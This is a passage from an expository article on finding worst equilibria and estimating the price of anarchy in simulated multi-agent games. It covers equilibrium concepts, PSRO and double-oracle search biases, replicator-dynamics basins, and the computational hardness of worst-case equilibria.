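# Searching for the worst equilibrium and measuring the price of anarchy in simulated multi-agent systems

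## What are a worst equilibrium and the price of anarchy?

When drivers choose routes, firms set prices or programs bid in an online auction, how well each one does depends on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no participant could do better by changing only their own choice. A game can have many equilibria, and the participants may do much better in some than in others. The worst equilibrium is the one with the poorest result for the group as a whole. The price of anarchy compares that result with the best one the group could reach if somebody dictated everyone's choices. A price of anarchy of 2 means that the group gets half of the best possible result in the worst equilibrium.

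Analysts can find every equilibrium of a small game by hand. For a large system that exists only as a computer simulation, they have to search, and an ordinary search stops at the first equilibrium it finds. Researchers have developed methods that search specifically for the most harmful equilibria, and others that estimate the price of anarchy from simulated play. Both kinds of method rely on a few definitions, which a very small game can illustrate.

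Two agents each pick a communication protocol, A, B or C, without consulting each other. If they pick the same one they can talk, and each earns 5 on A, 3 on B or 1 on C. If they pick different ones, both earn nothing.

| | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 5 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| **Agent picks B** | 0 each | 3 each | 0 each |
| **Agent picks C** | 0 each | 0 each | 1 each |

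### Payoffs, regret and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of a set of agents, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A strategy profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ lists one strategy per agent, and $u_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s payoff when everyone plays according to $s$. The shorthand $s_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$.

A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as "play A". A mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ is a probability distribution over pure strategies, so an agent using one in effect rolls a weighted die. The payoff from a profile of mixed strategies is the average over all the ways the dice can fall:

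$$u_i(\sigma) = \sum_{s} \Big(\prod_{j} \sigma_j(s_j)\Big)\, u_i(s).$$

The product is there because the agents roll independently.

Regret measures how much an agent is losing by sticking to its strategy. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of how to analyse games by simulation, define it for a single agent and then for a whole profile:

$$r_i(\sigma) = \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma), \qquad r(\sigma) = \max_i r_i(\sigma).$$

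Agent $i$'s possible gain is the best payoff it could get by changing its own strategy while all the others keep theirs, minus its current payoff. The regret of the profile is the largest such gain among the agents. If one agent plays A and the other plays B, the agent playing A would gain 3 by switching and the agent playing B would gain 5, so the profile's regret is 5.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a profile with $r(\sigma) = 0$. Equivalently, $u_i(\sigma) \ge u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i})$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$. Both agents playing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both playing C. When both play C, each earns 1, a fifth of what it would earn if both played A, but an agent that switches to A alone earns 0.

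Exact equilibria are often too hard to compute, so analysts work with approximate ones, which are profiles with $r(\sigma) \le \varepsilon$ for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The tolerance is in units of payoff and has to be small relative to the payoffs at stake. With $\varepsilon = 3$, a profile with one agent on B and the other on C would count as an approximate equilibrium of the protocol game, although both agents earn nothing. Some papers use a proportional tolerance instead. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015), a profile counts if no agent can cut its cost by more than a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$.

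### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Agents at a Nash equilibrium choose independently. Two wider notions of equilibrium drop that requirement. Imagine a mediator who draws a whole profile from a publicly known joint distribution $\pi$ and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, every recommendation $s_i$ and every alternative $s_i'$,

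$$\sum_{s_{-i}} \pi(s_i, s_{-i})\,\big[u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i})\big] \le 0.$$

An agent that has heard its recommendation, and has worked out what this implies about the others, cannot gain by doing something else.

A traffic light is the usual example of a correlated equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) describes a junction where two drivers each either go or wait. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11, so both wait with probability 100/121 and they crash with probability 1/121. A light that uses a coin flip to decide who goes prevents both outcomes, and neither driver gains by disobeying it.

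For a coarse correlated equilibrium the agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before it hears the recommendation. The condition is that for every agent $i$ and every fixed strategy $s_i'$,

$$\sum_{s} \pi(s)\,\big[u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s)\big] \le 0.$$

This condition is easier to satisfy. Suppose a mediator in the protocol game tells both agents to play A nine times in ten, and the rest of the time tells one to play B and the other to play C. Each agent earns 4.5 on average. Ignoring the mediator and always playing A would also earn 4.5 on average, and always playing B or C would earn much less, so neither agent gains by opting out in advance. But the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium, because an agent told to play B can infer that the other was told to play C, and would gain 1 by playing C too.

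Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Moving to a broader class can therefore lower the welfare of the worst equilibrium but cannot raise it, so a claim about "the worst equilibrium" is incomplete unless the class is specified.

### The seven equilibria of the protocol game

The protocol game has seven Nash equilibria, including the three obvious ones. If one agent sometimes plays a protocol that the other never plays, that choice always earns 0, and the agent could do better by switching to a protocol the other does use. So at any Nash equilibrium, both agents use the same set of protocols. The three protocols form seven non-empty sets, and each gives exactly one equilibrium.

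An agent is willing to mix only if every protocol in its mix earns the same. When all three are in use, and the other agent plays them with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, this means

$$5p_A = 3p_B = 1p_C = v,$$

where $v$ is the common payoff. Hence $p_A = v/5$, $p_B = v/3$ and $p_C = v$. The probabilities must sum to one, so $v\,(1/5 + 1/3 + 1) = 1$, which gives $v = 15/23$. The same calculation with one protocol left out gives the equilibria that mix two.

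| Protocols in use | Probabilities | Payoff to each agent | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A, B | 3/8, 5/8 | 15/8 ≈ 1.88 | 3.75 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 1/6, 5/6 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 1.67 |
| B, C | 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1.50 |
| A, B, C | 3/23, 5/23, 15/23 | 15/23 ≈ 0.65 | 1.30 |

In the mixed equilibria, agents play the less valuable protocols more often. Each agent must be indifferent between the protocols it mixes, and a valuable protocol has the same expected payoff as a poor one only if the other agent plays it less often. At the fully mixed equilibrium, the agents fail to match about 51% of the time, and when they do match, it is mostly on C. Three of the four mixed equilibria are worse than both agents settling on C, so an analyst who checked only pure strategies would miss the worst equilibrium.

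An agent can also guarantee itself 15/23 on average, whatever the other agent does, by playing A, B and C with probabilities 3/23, 5/23 and 15/23. It therefore earns at least that much at any Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, so the fully mixed profile is the worst equilibrium in all three classes. Although the agents' interests coincide completely, at this equilibrium each earns only what it could have guaranteed against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

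A similar result holds beyond this example, in games where agents spread themselves over identical resources and the cost of a resource rises with the number of agents on it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected cost at the fully mixed equilibrium of such a game equals the cost an agent could guarantee itself against opponents who randomise independently to harm it.

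### Worst by what measure?

Ranking equilibria takes a number that scores an outcome for the whole group. The usual choice for this number, called welfare, is the sum of payoffs, $W(\sigma) = \sum_i u_i(\sigma)$. Egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worst-off agent, $\min_i u_i(\sigma)$. Nash welfare multiplies the payoffs together, usually followed by an $n$-th root, and makes sense when payoffs are not negative. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Properties in Simulation-Based Games*, treat all of these as cases of one formula, the power mean:

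$$W_\rho(\sigma) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} u_i(\sigma)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}.$$

When $\rho = 1$, this is the average payoff, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum. As $\rho$ approaches 0, it becomes the Nash version, and as $\rho$ goes to minus infinity, only the worst-off agent's payoff counts.

In the protocol game, the choice doesn't affect the ranking, because the two agents earn the same as each other at every equilibrium. It matters when their payoffs are unequal. In a modified version of the game, a match on A pays the two agents 4 and 4, a match on B pays 7 and 2, a match on C pays 15 and 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. The three matches are still the pure equilibria.

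| Match on | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 4 | **8** | 16 | 4 |
| B | 7 and 2 | 9 | **14** | 2 |
| C | 15 and 1 | 16 | 15 | **1** |

The worst pure equilibrium is A by the sum, B by the product and C by the egalitarian measure. C has the highest total payoff of the three, but it is also the only one that leaves an agent with almost nothing. The choice of measure can't be settled mathematically, so the analyst has to decide which kind of harm matters before starting the search.

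### The two ratios

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the chosen class of equilibria. For a game in which agents collect payoffs,

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\max_s W(s)}{\min_{\sigma \in \mathcal{E}} W(\sigma)}, \qquad \text{price of stability} = \frac{\max_s W(s)}{\max_{\sigma \in \mathcal{E}} W(\sigma)}.$$

The numerator ranges over all profiles, whether or not they are equilibria. Where agents bear costs, such as travel time, the fractions turn over so that a bigger number still means a bigger loss. With $C$ for total cost,

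$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\max_{\sigma \in \mathcal{E}} C(\sigma)}{\min_s C(s)}, \qquad \text{price of stability} = \frac{\min_{\sigma \in \mathcal{E}} C(\sigma)}{\min_s C(s)}.$$

For payoffs, Roughgarden divides the equilibrium value by the optimal value, so a price of anarchy of 1/2 in that work corresponds to 2 under the definition above.

In the protocol game, the best achievable welfare is 10. The worst pure equilibrium has welfare 2, so the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is 5. The worst Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, has welfare 30/23, so the price of anarchy over all Nash equilibria is 23/3, or about 7.7. The price of stability is 1 because the best outcome, both agents on A, is an equilibrium.

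Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the price of anarchy as a ratio to measure how much performance the internet loses because users and service providers act selfishly, with no authority to coordinate them. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) is the journal version of a 1999 conference paper. They first called the ratio the "coordination ratio", and the present name dates from a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but that presupposes some implicit coordination, and they wanted to measure the loss from having none.

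The simplest case that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied has two agents, each sending one unit of traffic over either of two identical links. The delay on a link equals its traffic, and the goal for the system is to minimize the expected load on the busier link. Taking different links is an equilibrium and gives the optimal load of 1. Choosing links by fair coin flips is also an equilibrium, but half the time both agents pick the same link and the load is 2, so the expected load is 3/2. As in the protocol game, the worst equilibrium is a mixed one. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the price of anarchy for two identical links is 3/2 however many agents there are.

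With more links, how bad an equilibrium looks depends increasingly on whether cost is measured as the average delay across agents or the load on the busiest link. In one equilibrium, $m$ agents with one unit of load each choose at random among $m$ links. Each agent then expects a delay of $2 - 1/m$, less than twice the optimum. But the expected load on the busiest link grows without limit relative to the optimum as $m$ increases, roughly in proportion to $\log m / \log\log m$.

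The price of stability came five years after the conference paper. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) observed that users in many networks are partly coordinated, because a protocol proposes an arrangement that they either accept or defect from. A designer therefore wants the best arrangement from which nobody defects, and the price of stability measures how much worse that arrangement is than the best one overall. Some of the same researchers had used this ratio in earlier work under the name "optimistic price of anarchy".

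In an example from their paper, the two ratios differ as much as they do in the protocol game. Suppose $k$ users must connect the same two points using one of two links, which cost 1 and $k$, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who moves alone to the cheap link also pays 1, so nobody has a reason to move. The price of anarchy is $k$ and the price of stability is 1.

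The best equilibrium can also be worse than the optimum. In another of their networks, $k$ users can share one path costing slightly more than 1, while user $i$ also has a private path costing $1/i$. The total cost is lowest when everyone shares. But user $k$ saves a little by switching to a private path, which raises everyone else's share. User $k-1$ then switches too, and so on until all the users are on private paths. That is the only equilibrium, and it costs $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$, about 5.2 for a hundred users. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that under equal cost-sharing the price of stability never exceeds this sum.

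The price of anarchy is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero is set. Piliouras and colleagues stress that adding a constant to every cost changes the price of anarchy but not any agent's incentives. The same is true of payoffs. Adding 1 to every entry in the protocol game, including mismatches, leaves the seven equilibria unchanged but lowers the price of anarchy over all of them from about 7.7 to about 3.6. Subtracting a constant instead raises the ratio, which grows without bound as the worst equilibrium's welfare approaches zero.

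This affects well-known guarantees too. In congestion games, agents share resources such as roads. The price of anarchy in these games is at most 5/2 when the cost of a resource with $x$ users is $ax + b$ and both $a$ and $b$ are nonnegative. Roughgarden shows that this bound covers correlated and coarse correlated equilibria as well as Nash equilibria. Piliouras and colleagues allowed $b$ to be negative while keeping every actual cost positive and rising with use. They found that the price of anarchy then has no finite bound, even with two agents and two strategies each.

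Subtracting instead of dividing avoids the problem. Cousins and colleagues propose an anarchy gap, which in its simplest form is the best achievable welfare minus the welfare of the worst equilibrium. For the protocol game, the gap is about 8.7, with or without the extra 1. But the gap is measured in units of payoff, so we can't use it to directly compare two systems with different units. A price of anarchy is informative when zero payoff or zero cost means something real, such as no trade or no delay.

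### Games known only through a simulator

For most systems of practical interest, nobody can write down the payoff table, so an analyst relies on a simulator, a program that takes one strategy for each agent, plays out the interaction and returns the payoffs, usually with random noise. The analyst picks a limited set of strategies, runs the simulator many times on each profile and averages the results. The table of averages is an empirical game, an estimate of one part of the full game. Wellman and colleagues build one for three bidders in a series of three auctions, where each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its winnings. In the estimated table, the only pure equilibrium has everyone bidding 30%. An analyst who is testing a system for failures has good reason to look for the worst equilibrium rather than a typical one, because finding a good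 equilibrium doesn't rule out bad ones. Someone who found both agents on protocol A would report no loss, even though the loss in that game can be nearly eightfold. A limit on the damage at the worst equilibrium also holds at every other equilibrium, so, as Roughgarden notes, the analyst doesn't have to predict which one the agents will reach. For an empirical game, the limit is only as reliable as the payoff estimates, and it covers only the strategies the analyst simulated.

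## Why does an ordinary equilibrium search miss the worst outcome?

An analyst who picks the strategies for an empirical game by hand can easily leave out ones that matter. One of the most popular ways to automate the choice is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with a few strategies, often a single one per agent that acts at random, and repeats four steps:

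1. Fill in the empirical game's payoff table by simulating every combination of the strategies held so far.
2. Pick a profile $\sigma$ from the table, usually a mixed one, as a target. The component that does this is the meta-solver.
3. For each agent $i$, train a new strategy that earns $i$ as much as possible while the others play $\sigma_{-i}$. The component that does this is the oracle. It is usually a reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error.
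4. Add the new strategies to the table and return to step 1, simulating only the missing combinations.

While one agent trains, the others don't learn, so it faces a fixed environment and ordinary single-agent methods work. Filling in the payoff table takes the most computation, because it has $K^n$ entries when each of $n$ agents has $K$ strategies.

Lanctot and colleagues recover several older algorithms by changing the meta-solver. PSRO becomes iterated best response if the target is always the newest strategy, fictitious play (a method from 1951) if the target gives equal weight to every strategy so far, and double oracle if the target is a Nash equilibrium of the table.

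### Double oracle and the first equilibrium it meets

Double oracle stops when neither agent's best response is new. At that point, the table already contains a strategy for each agent that does as well against the target $\sigma$ as anything in the full game. Because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the table, even that strategy would earn the agent no more than it already gets. So no agent can gain by switching to any other strategy, and $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium of the full game. If the game is finite, the algorithm eventually reaches such a point, though it may have to add every strategy first.

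This guarantee covers only one equilibrium and doesn't specify which. Double oracle was designed for two-player zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each agent gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which one the search finds. Much of the current work stays in that setting. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), for example, aim to make the search converge faster in *Virtual Double Oracle*. In their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe that PSRO research mostly looks for a single sample equilibrium and has done little on computing several. Researchers who do care which equilibrium they find have tended to want a good one. For example, Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025) skew the search towards high welfare in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent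 Reinforcement Learning*.

The Traveler's Dilemma shows how little welfare affects double oracle's search. *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024) uses a small version in which two travellers each claim a whole number from 1 to 5. Both receive the lower claim plus 1, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 more and the higher claimant 2 less. If both claim 5, each gets 6, but a traveller who claims 4 against a 5 gets 7.

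Suppose double oracle starts with the claim 5. The best response is 4, and once 4 is in the table, the table's only equilibrium is for both travellers to claim 4. The best response to that is 3, and the search continues through 2 to 1, where it stops. Each traveller's payoff has fallen from 6 to 2. The game's only equilibrium is for both to claim 1, so double oracle has not missed an equilibrium, and an analyst looking for the worst one would want the same answer. Wang and Wellman point out that someone might well prefer both travellers claiming 5, where each could gain only 1 by deviating, and that the algorithm does not account for this difference.

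Wang and Wellman ran double oracle on a bargaining game with many equilibria. The equilibria it found had an average total payoff of 9.21, but when they changed what the oracle maximises, they reached equilibria with an average of 13.93. They conclude that double oracle can stop at an equilibrium "with arbitrary features", almost entirely determined by the starting strategies and the tie-breaking rule. Double oracle missed better equilibria in this case, but nothing in the procedure prevents it from missing worse ones.

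### The starting strategies decide the answer

In the three-protocol game, a search that starts with A stops at once. The target is both agents playing A, and the best response to A is A, so the search adds nothing new to the table. A search that starts with an agent that picks a protocol at random also ends with both agents playing A. Against the random agent, A earns 5/3 on average, B earns 1 and C earns 1/3, so the oracle adds A. Both agents playing A is then the table's only equilibrium.

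A search that starts with A and B also fails to find C. If the target plays A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, then A earns $5p$, B earns $3(1-p)$ and C earns nothing. The better of A and B always earns at least 15/8, so C is never a best response. No other starting set grows either, because a protocol outside the set earns nothing against the protocols inside it. The analyst's estimate of the price of anarchy therefore depends entirely on the starting set, shown in the first column below.

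| Protocols held at the start | Price of anarchy, pure equilibria | Price of anarchy, all Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 5/3 | 8/3 |
| B and C | 3 | 4 |
| A and C | 5 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 5 | 23/3 |

These figures assume that the analyst finds every equilibrium in the table and also takes the best achievable welfare from it. A search that starts with C alone finds the worst pure equilibrium, but it finds no better outcome to compare it with, so the measured loss is zero.

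A better meta-solver doesn't help here. Lanctot and colleagues noted that double oracle can "overfit to a specific equilibrium" outside zero-sum games, and they proposed targets that give every strategy in the table at least a small probability. Bighashdel and colleagues suggest finding all the equilibria of the table and training a response to each. With A and B in the table, both proposals still produce targets that mix only A and B, and C earns nothing against those. As long as the oracle is exact and maximises the agent's own payoff, a strategy can enter only if it is a best response to some mixture of strategies already in the table. To add C, the analyst has to include it from the start, add strategies at random, or change the response objective.

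### Random restarts favour large basins

Suppose now that the table does contain all three protocols, and the analyst only has to find the equilibria in it. A common tool is replicator dynamics, a model borrowed from evolutionary biology. It treats a mixed strategy as the make-up of a large population, in which a strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average. In the single-population version, both agents draw on the same population. If $x_k$ is the share playing protocol $k$ and $v_k$ is the value of a match on it, then

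$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\,(v_k x_k - \bar{u}), \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_j v_j x_j^2.$$

A single run finds at most one equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues note that analysts therefore commonly run the procedure from many starting points to find others. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium form its basin of attraction, and the probability that a random restart finds that equilibrium equals the basin's share of all starting points.

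For the protocol game, these shares can be worked out exactly. Comparing the growth of A and B gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_A}{x_B} = 5x_A - 3x_B.$$

If A earns more than B now, the ratio $x_A/x_B$ rises, so A keeps earning more. The same is true of every pair, so the protocol that earns the most at the start takes over. C takes over only if $x_C > 5x_A$ and $x_C > 3x_B$. Since the shares sum to one, C must start with more than 15/23 of the population, about 65%.

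The possible starting points form a triangle. With $x_A$ and $x_B$ as coordinates, its corners are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and its area is 1/2. The basin of C is a four-sided region inside it. One corner is $(0,0)$, where everyone plays C, and the others are the three mixed equilibria that involve C: $(1/6, 0)$, $(3/23, 5/23)$ and $(0, 1/4)$. The region's share of the triangle is therefore

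$$\frac{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac{5}{23} + \tfrac{3}{23}\cdot\tfrac14\right)}{\tfrac12} = \frac{19}{276} \approx 6.9\%.$$

The same calculation gives 63/184 for B, about 34%, and 325/552 for A, about 59%. The chance of finding C at least once in $n$ restarts is $1 - (1 - 19/276)^n$. Ten restarts miss C about half the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 42 restarts.

The worse C is, the harder it is to find. If the payoff for a match on C were 0.1 instead of 1, the price of anarchy over pure equilibria would be 50 instead of 5. But the basin of C would shrink to about 0.12% of the triangle, and the search would need roughly 2,400 restarts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

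Restarting the search will not find the fully mixed equilibrium, which is the worst one, no matter how many restarts are used. A run ends at a mixed equilibrium only if it starts at the equilibrium itself or exactly on a border between basins, and the borders have no area. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) prove more generally that the starting points that lead to unstable equilibria have zero total volume in the coordination games and linear congestion games they study. An analyst relying on restarts would therefore report a price of anarchy of at most 5 for the protocol game, when it is about 7.7 over all Nash equilibria. Whether an equilibrium this unstable matters in practice depends on how real agents learn.

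The bias is towards equilibria with large basins, which aren't always the good ones. Panageas and Piliouras also analyse the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each earn 5 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare, while a hunter who hunts hare alone earns 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Both hunting hare is the worst equilibrium, but hare is the safer choice, and about 74% of starting points lead there, so a search with a few restarts would almost certainly find it. The share depends on the dynamics and on which starting points are allowed. Panageas and Piliouras let the hunters start with different probabilities of choosing stag. If both had to start with the same probability, the share would be two thirds.

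Averaging welfare over the random restarts would measure typical performance, not the worst equilibrium. In the protocol game, this average is about 8.1, and dividing the optimum of 10 by it gives about 1.24. Panageas and Piliouras call this ratio the average price of anarchy. They show that in coordination games with two options it never exceeds about 1.21, even though the ordinary price of anarchy grows without limit as one option becomes more valuable than the other.

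### Missing equilibria and false equilibria

A table that covers only some of the strategies can leave out a harmful equilibrium because the search never generated the strategies involved, as happens with C. It can also contain a false equilibrium, a profile that looks stable only because the table omits a strategy that some player would gain by switching to.

Wellman and colleagues discuss a two-agent game with several false equilibria. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 give payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 respectively, whatever the other agent does. Strategy 4 gives payoffs of 4, 6, 8 and 4 against strategies 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, so it is always the best choice. If the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order, the apparent equilibrium becomes less stable at each step until strategy 4 is added.

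| Strategies in the table | Apparent equilibrium | Sum of payoffs | Regret in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both play 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | both play 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | both play 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | both play 4 | 8 | 0 |

An analyst who stopped after the first row would report an equilibrium with a welfare of 2, but the only real equilibrium has a welfare of 8. A search for the worst equilibrium is especially prone to this mistake because it selects the candidate with the lowest welfare, even if it isn't a real equilibrium.

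An analyst can catch false equilibria by testing each candidate against the full strategy space. Adding strategies can raise a profile's regret but never lower it, so a single profitable deviation permanently refutes a candidate. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because an oracle that learns by trial and error may overlook a better response. The regret it measures is therefore only a lower bound. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a profile that has survived as much search as the analyst's resources allow. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) has this limitation because one of its two oracles is approximate, so its double oracle reaches only an approximate equilibrium of the empirical game.

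Testing candidate equilibria does not reveal a missing one. Both agents playing A has zero regret in the full protocol game, so it passes every test whether or not C exists. In zero-sum games, a set of strategies too small to contain an equilibrium leaves some agent open to exploitation, which signals that strategies are missing. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses this signal. It generates candidate strategies partly at random and keeps those that make the whole set less exploitable, until the set contains all the strategies needed for an equilibrium. In the protocol game, A alone already brings the lowest attainable regret to zero, so adding C would not improve the set by that standard.

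If the payoffs are exact and the analyst has removed every false equilibrium, the equilibria left in the table are a subset of the full game's equilibria, so the worst of them has at least as much welfare as the true worst. The best welfare in the table is also at most the best welfare in the full game. Any error in either value lowers the estimated price of anarchy, so the estimate may be too low but never too high.

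## How is the worst equilibrium of a known game computed, and how hard is it?

Finding the worst equilibrium can be hard even with a complete and exact payoff table, and the difficulty depends mostly on the class of equilibria. A computer can quickly find the worst correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium by solving a single linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. No known method finds the worst Nash equilibrium quickly in every game, even when there are only two agents.

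### Checking every pair of supports

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies it plays with positive probability. In a two-agent game, the analyst can guess a support for each agent and then test the guess. Let agent 1 play strategy $i$ with probability $x_i$ and agent 2 play strategy $j$ with probability $y_j$. If the supports are $S_1$ and $S_2$, agent 2's probabilities must satisfy

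$$\sum_{j \in S_2} u_1(i,j)\,y_j = v_1 \ \text{ for } i \in S_1, \qquad \sum_{j \in S_2} u_1(i,j)\,y_j \le v_1 \ \text{ for } i \notin S_1.$$

Every strategy that agent 1 uses then earns the same payoff $v_1$, and no other strategy earns more. Agent 1's probabilities must make the same true for agent 2, with payoff $v_2$. These conditions are linear, so a solver either finds suitable probabilities or proves that none exist.

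Support enumeration repeats this test for every pair of supports. To find the worst equilibrium, the analyst minimises $v_1 + v_2$ for each pair and keeps the lowest result. In the protocol game, each agent has seven possible supports, which gives 49 pairs. Only the seven pairs with identical supports pass, and they give the seven equilibria already listed.

With $m$ strategies per agent, the number of pairs of supports is $(2^m - 1)^2$, which is about a million for ten strategies and about a trillion for twenty. An analyst who wants any equilibrium can try small supports first and stop at the first success, which is often quick, but finding the worst one requires ruling out every remaining pair. With three or more agents, the equilibrium conditions involve products of different agents' probabilities, so they are no longer linear.

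### Putting the supports into one optimisation problem

A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent the choice of supports with switches, so that the analyst doesn't have to list the pairs. Give each strategy $i$ of agent 1 a switch $b_i$ that is either 0 or 1, and let $M_1$ be the difference between agent 1's highest and lowest payoffs. The programme is

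$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & v_1 + v_2 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \textstyle\sum_i x_i = 1, \quad 0 \le x_i \le 1 - b_i, \\
& 0 \le v_1 - \textstyle\sum_j u_1(i,j)\,y_j \le M_1 b_i,
\end{aligned}$$

together with the matching constraints for agent 2. When $b_i = 1$, agent 1 cannot play strategy $i$. When $b_i = 0$, it can, but the last constraint forces $i$ to be a best response. Both agents therefore play only best responses, which makes the profile a Nash equilibrium.

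At an equilibrium each agent's payoff equals its best-response payoff, so welfare is $v_1 + v_2$. This keeps the objective linear, whereas writing welfare in terms of the agents' strategies would normally introduce products such as $x_i y_j$. To find the worst equilibrium by egalitarian welfare, the analyst runs the programme twice, once to minimise $v_1$ and once to minimise $v_2$, and takes the lower answer.

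Solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the welfare of every equilibrium. It then splits the problem into two cases, one with a switch fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1, computes a new bound for each, and repeats. It drops any case whose bound is no lower than the welfare of the worst equilibrium found so far. If the analyst stops the solver early, the current bound limits how much worse the true worst equilibrium could be than the worst one found.

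Finding the worst equilibrium of the protocol game requires no branching. Agent 1's best-response payoff $v_1$ is at least as large as each of $5y_A$, $3y_B$ and $y_C$, and since the probabilities sum to one, $v_1$ can't be below 15/23. The same bound holds for $v_2$, and the fully mixed equilibrium reaches both bounds. In other games, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of strategies.

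### Why the extremes are harder to find than any one equilibrium

Finding even one Nash equilibrium of a two-agent game is thought to be hard. The problem is complete for a class called PPAD, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Every game has at least one equilibrium, but it may have none with welfare above or below a given threshold, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for that decision, meaning one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, would also give polynomial-time methods for satisfiability and thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

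Gilboa and Zemel proved the first results of this kind in 1989, including one for equilibria with high payoffs. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) obtained most of those results and several new ones from a single construction. The construction turns a logical formula into a game whose equilibria correspond to the ways of making the formula true.

The formula consists of clauses over $n$ variables. A clause is a list of literals, each a variable or its negation, and is true when at least one of its literals is true. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. In the game, each of two players picks a literal, a variable, a clause or a fallback strategy $f$. The payoffs below come from the revised construction in Conitzer and Sandholm's *New Complexity Results about Nash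 Equilibria*.

| Player's choice | Against a literal | Against a variable or clause | Against $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | $n-1$, or $n-4$ if the two contradict each other | $n-4$ | 0 |
| Variable | $n$, or 0 if the literal belongs to this variable | $n-4$ | 0 |
| Clause | $n$, or 0 if the literal is in this clause | $n-4$ | 0 |
| $f$ | $n-1$ | $n-1$ | $\varepsilon$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is a positive payoff that the analyst can set, not a tolerance. Both players choosing $f$ is always an equilibrium, because anything else earns 0 against $f$. For the same reason, if one player always chooses $f$, the other must always choose it too.

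In any other equilibrium, the players sometimes both avoid $f$. When they do, each must earn at least $n-1$ on average, since switching to $f$ would guarantee that much. But the two can then earn at most $2n-2$ between them, and they reach that total only by always picking literals that don't contradict each other. So neither player ever picks a variable or a clause. They also never pick $f$, because $f$ earns at least as much as any literal when the other player picks a literal, and more when the other picks $f$. If one player sometimes chose $f$, the other would therefore always choose it. So both players pick only literals. If a player picked the two literals of some variable with a combined probability below $1/n$, the other could earn more than $n-1$ by choosing that variable. Each player must therefore give each variable a probability of exactly $1/n$, and to avoid contradictions, both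 must put it on the same literal. Their choices then define an assignment of true or false to the variables.

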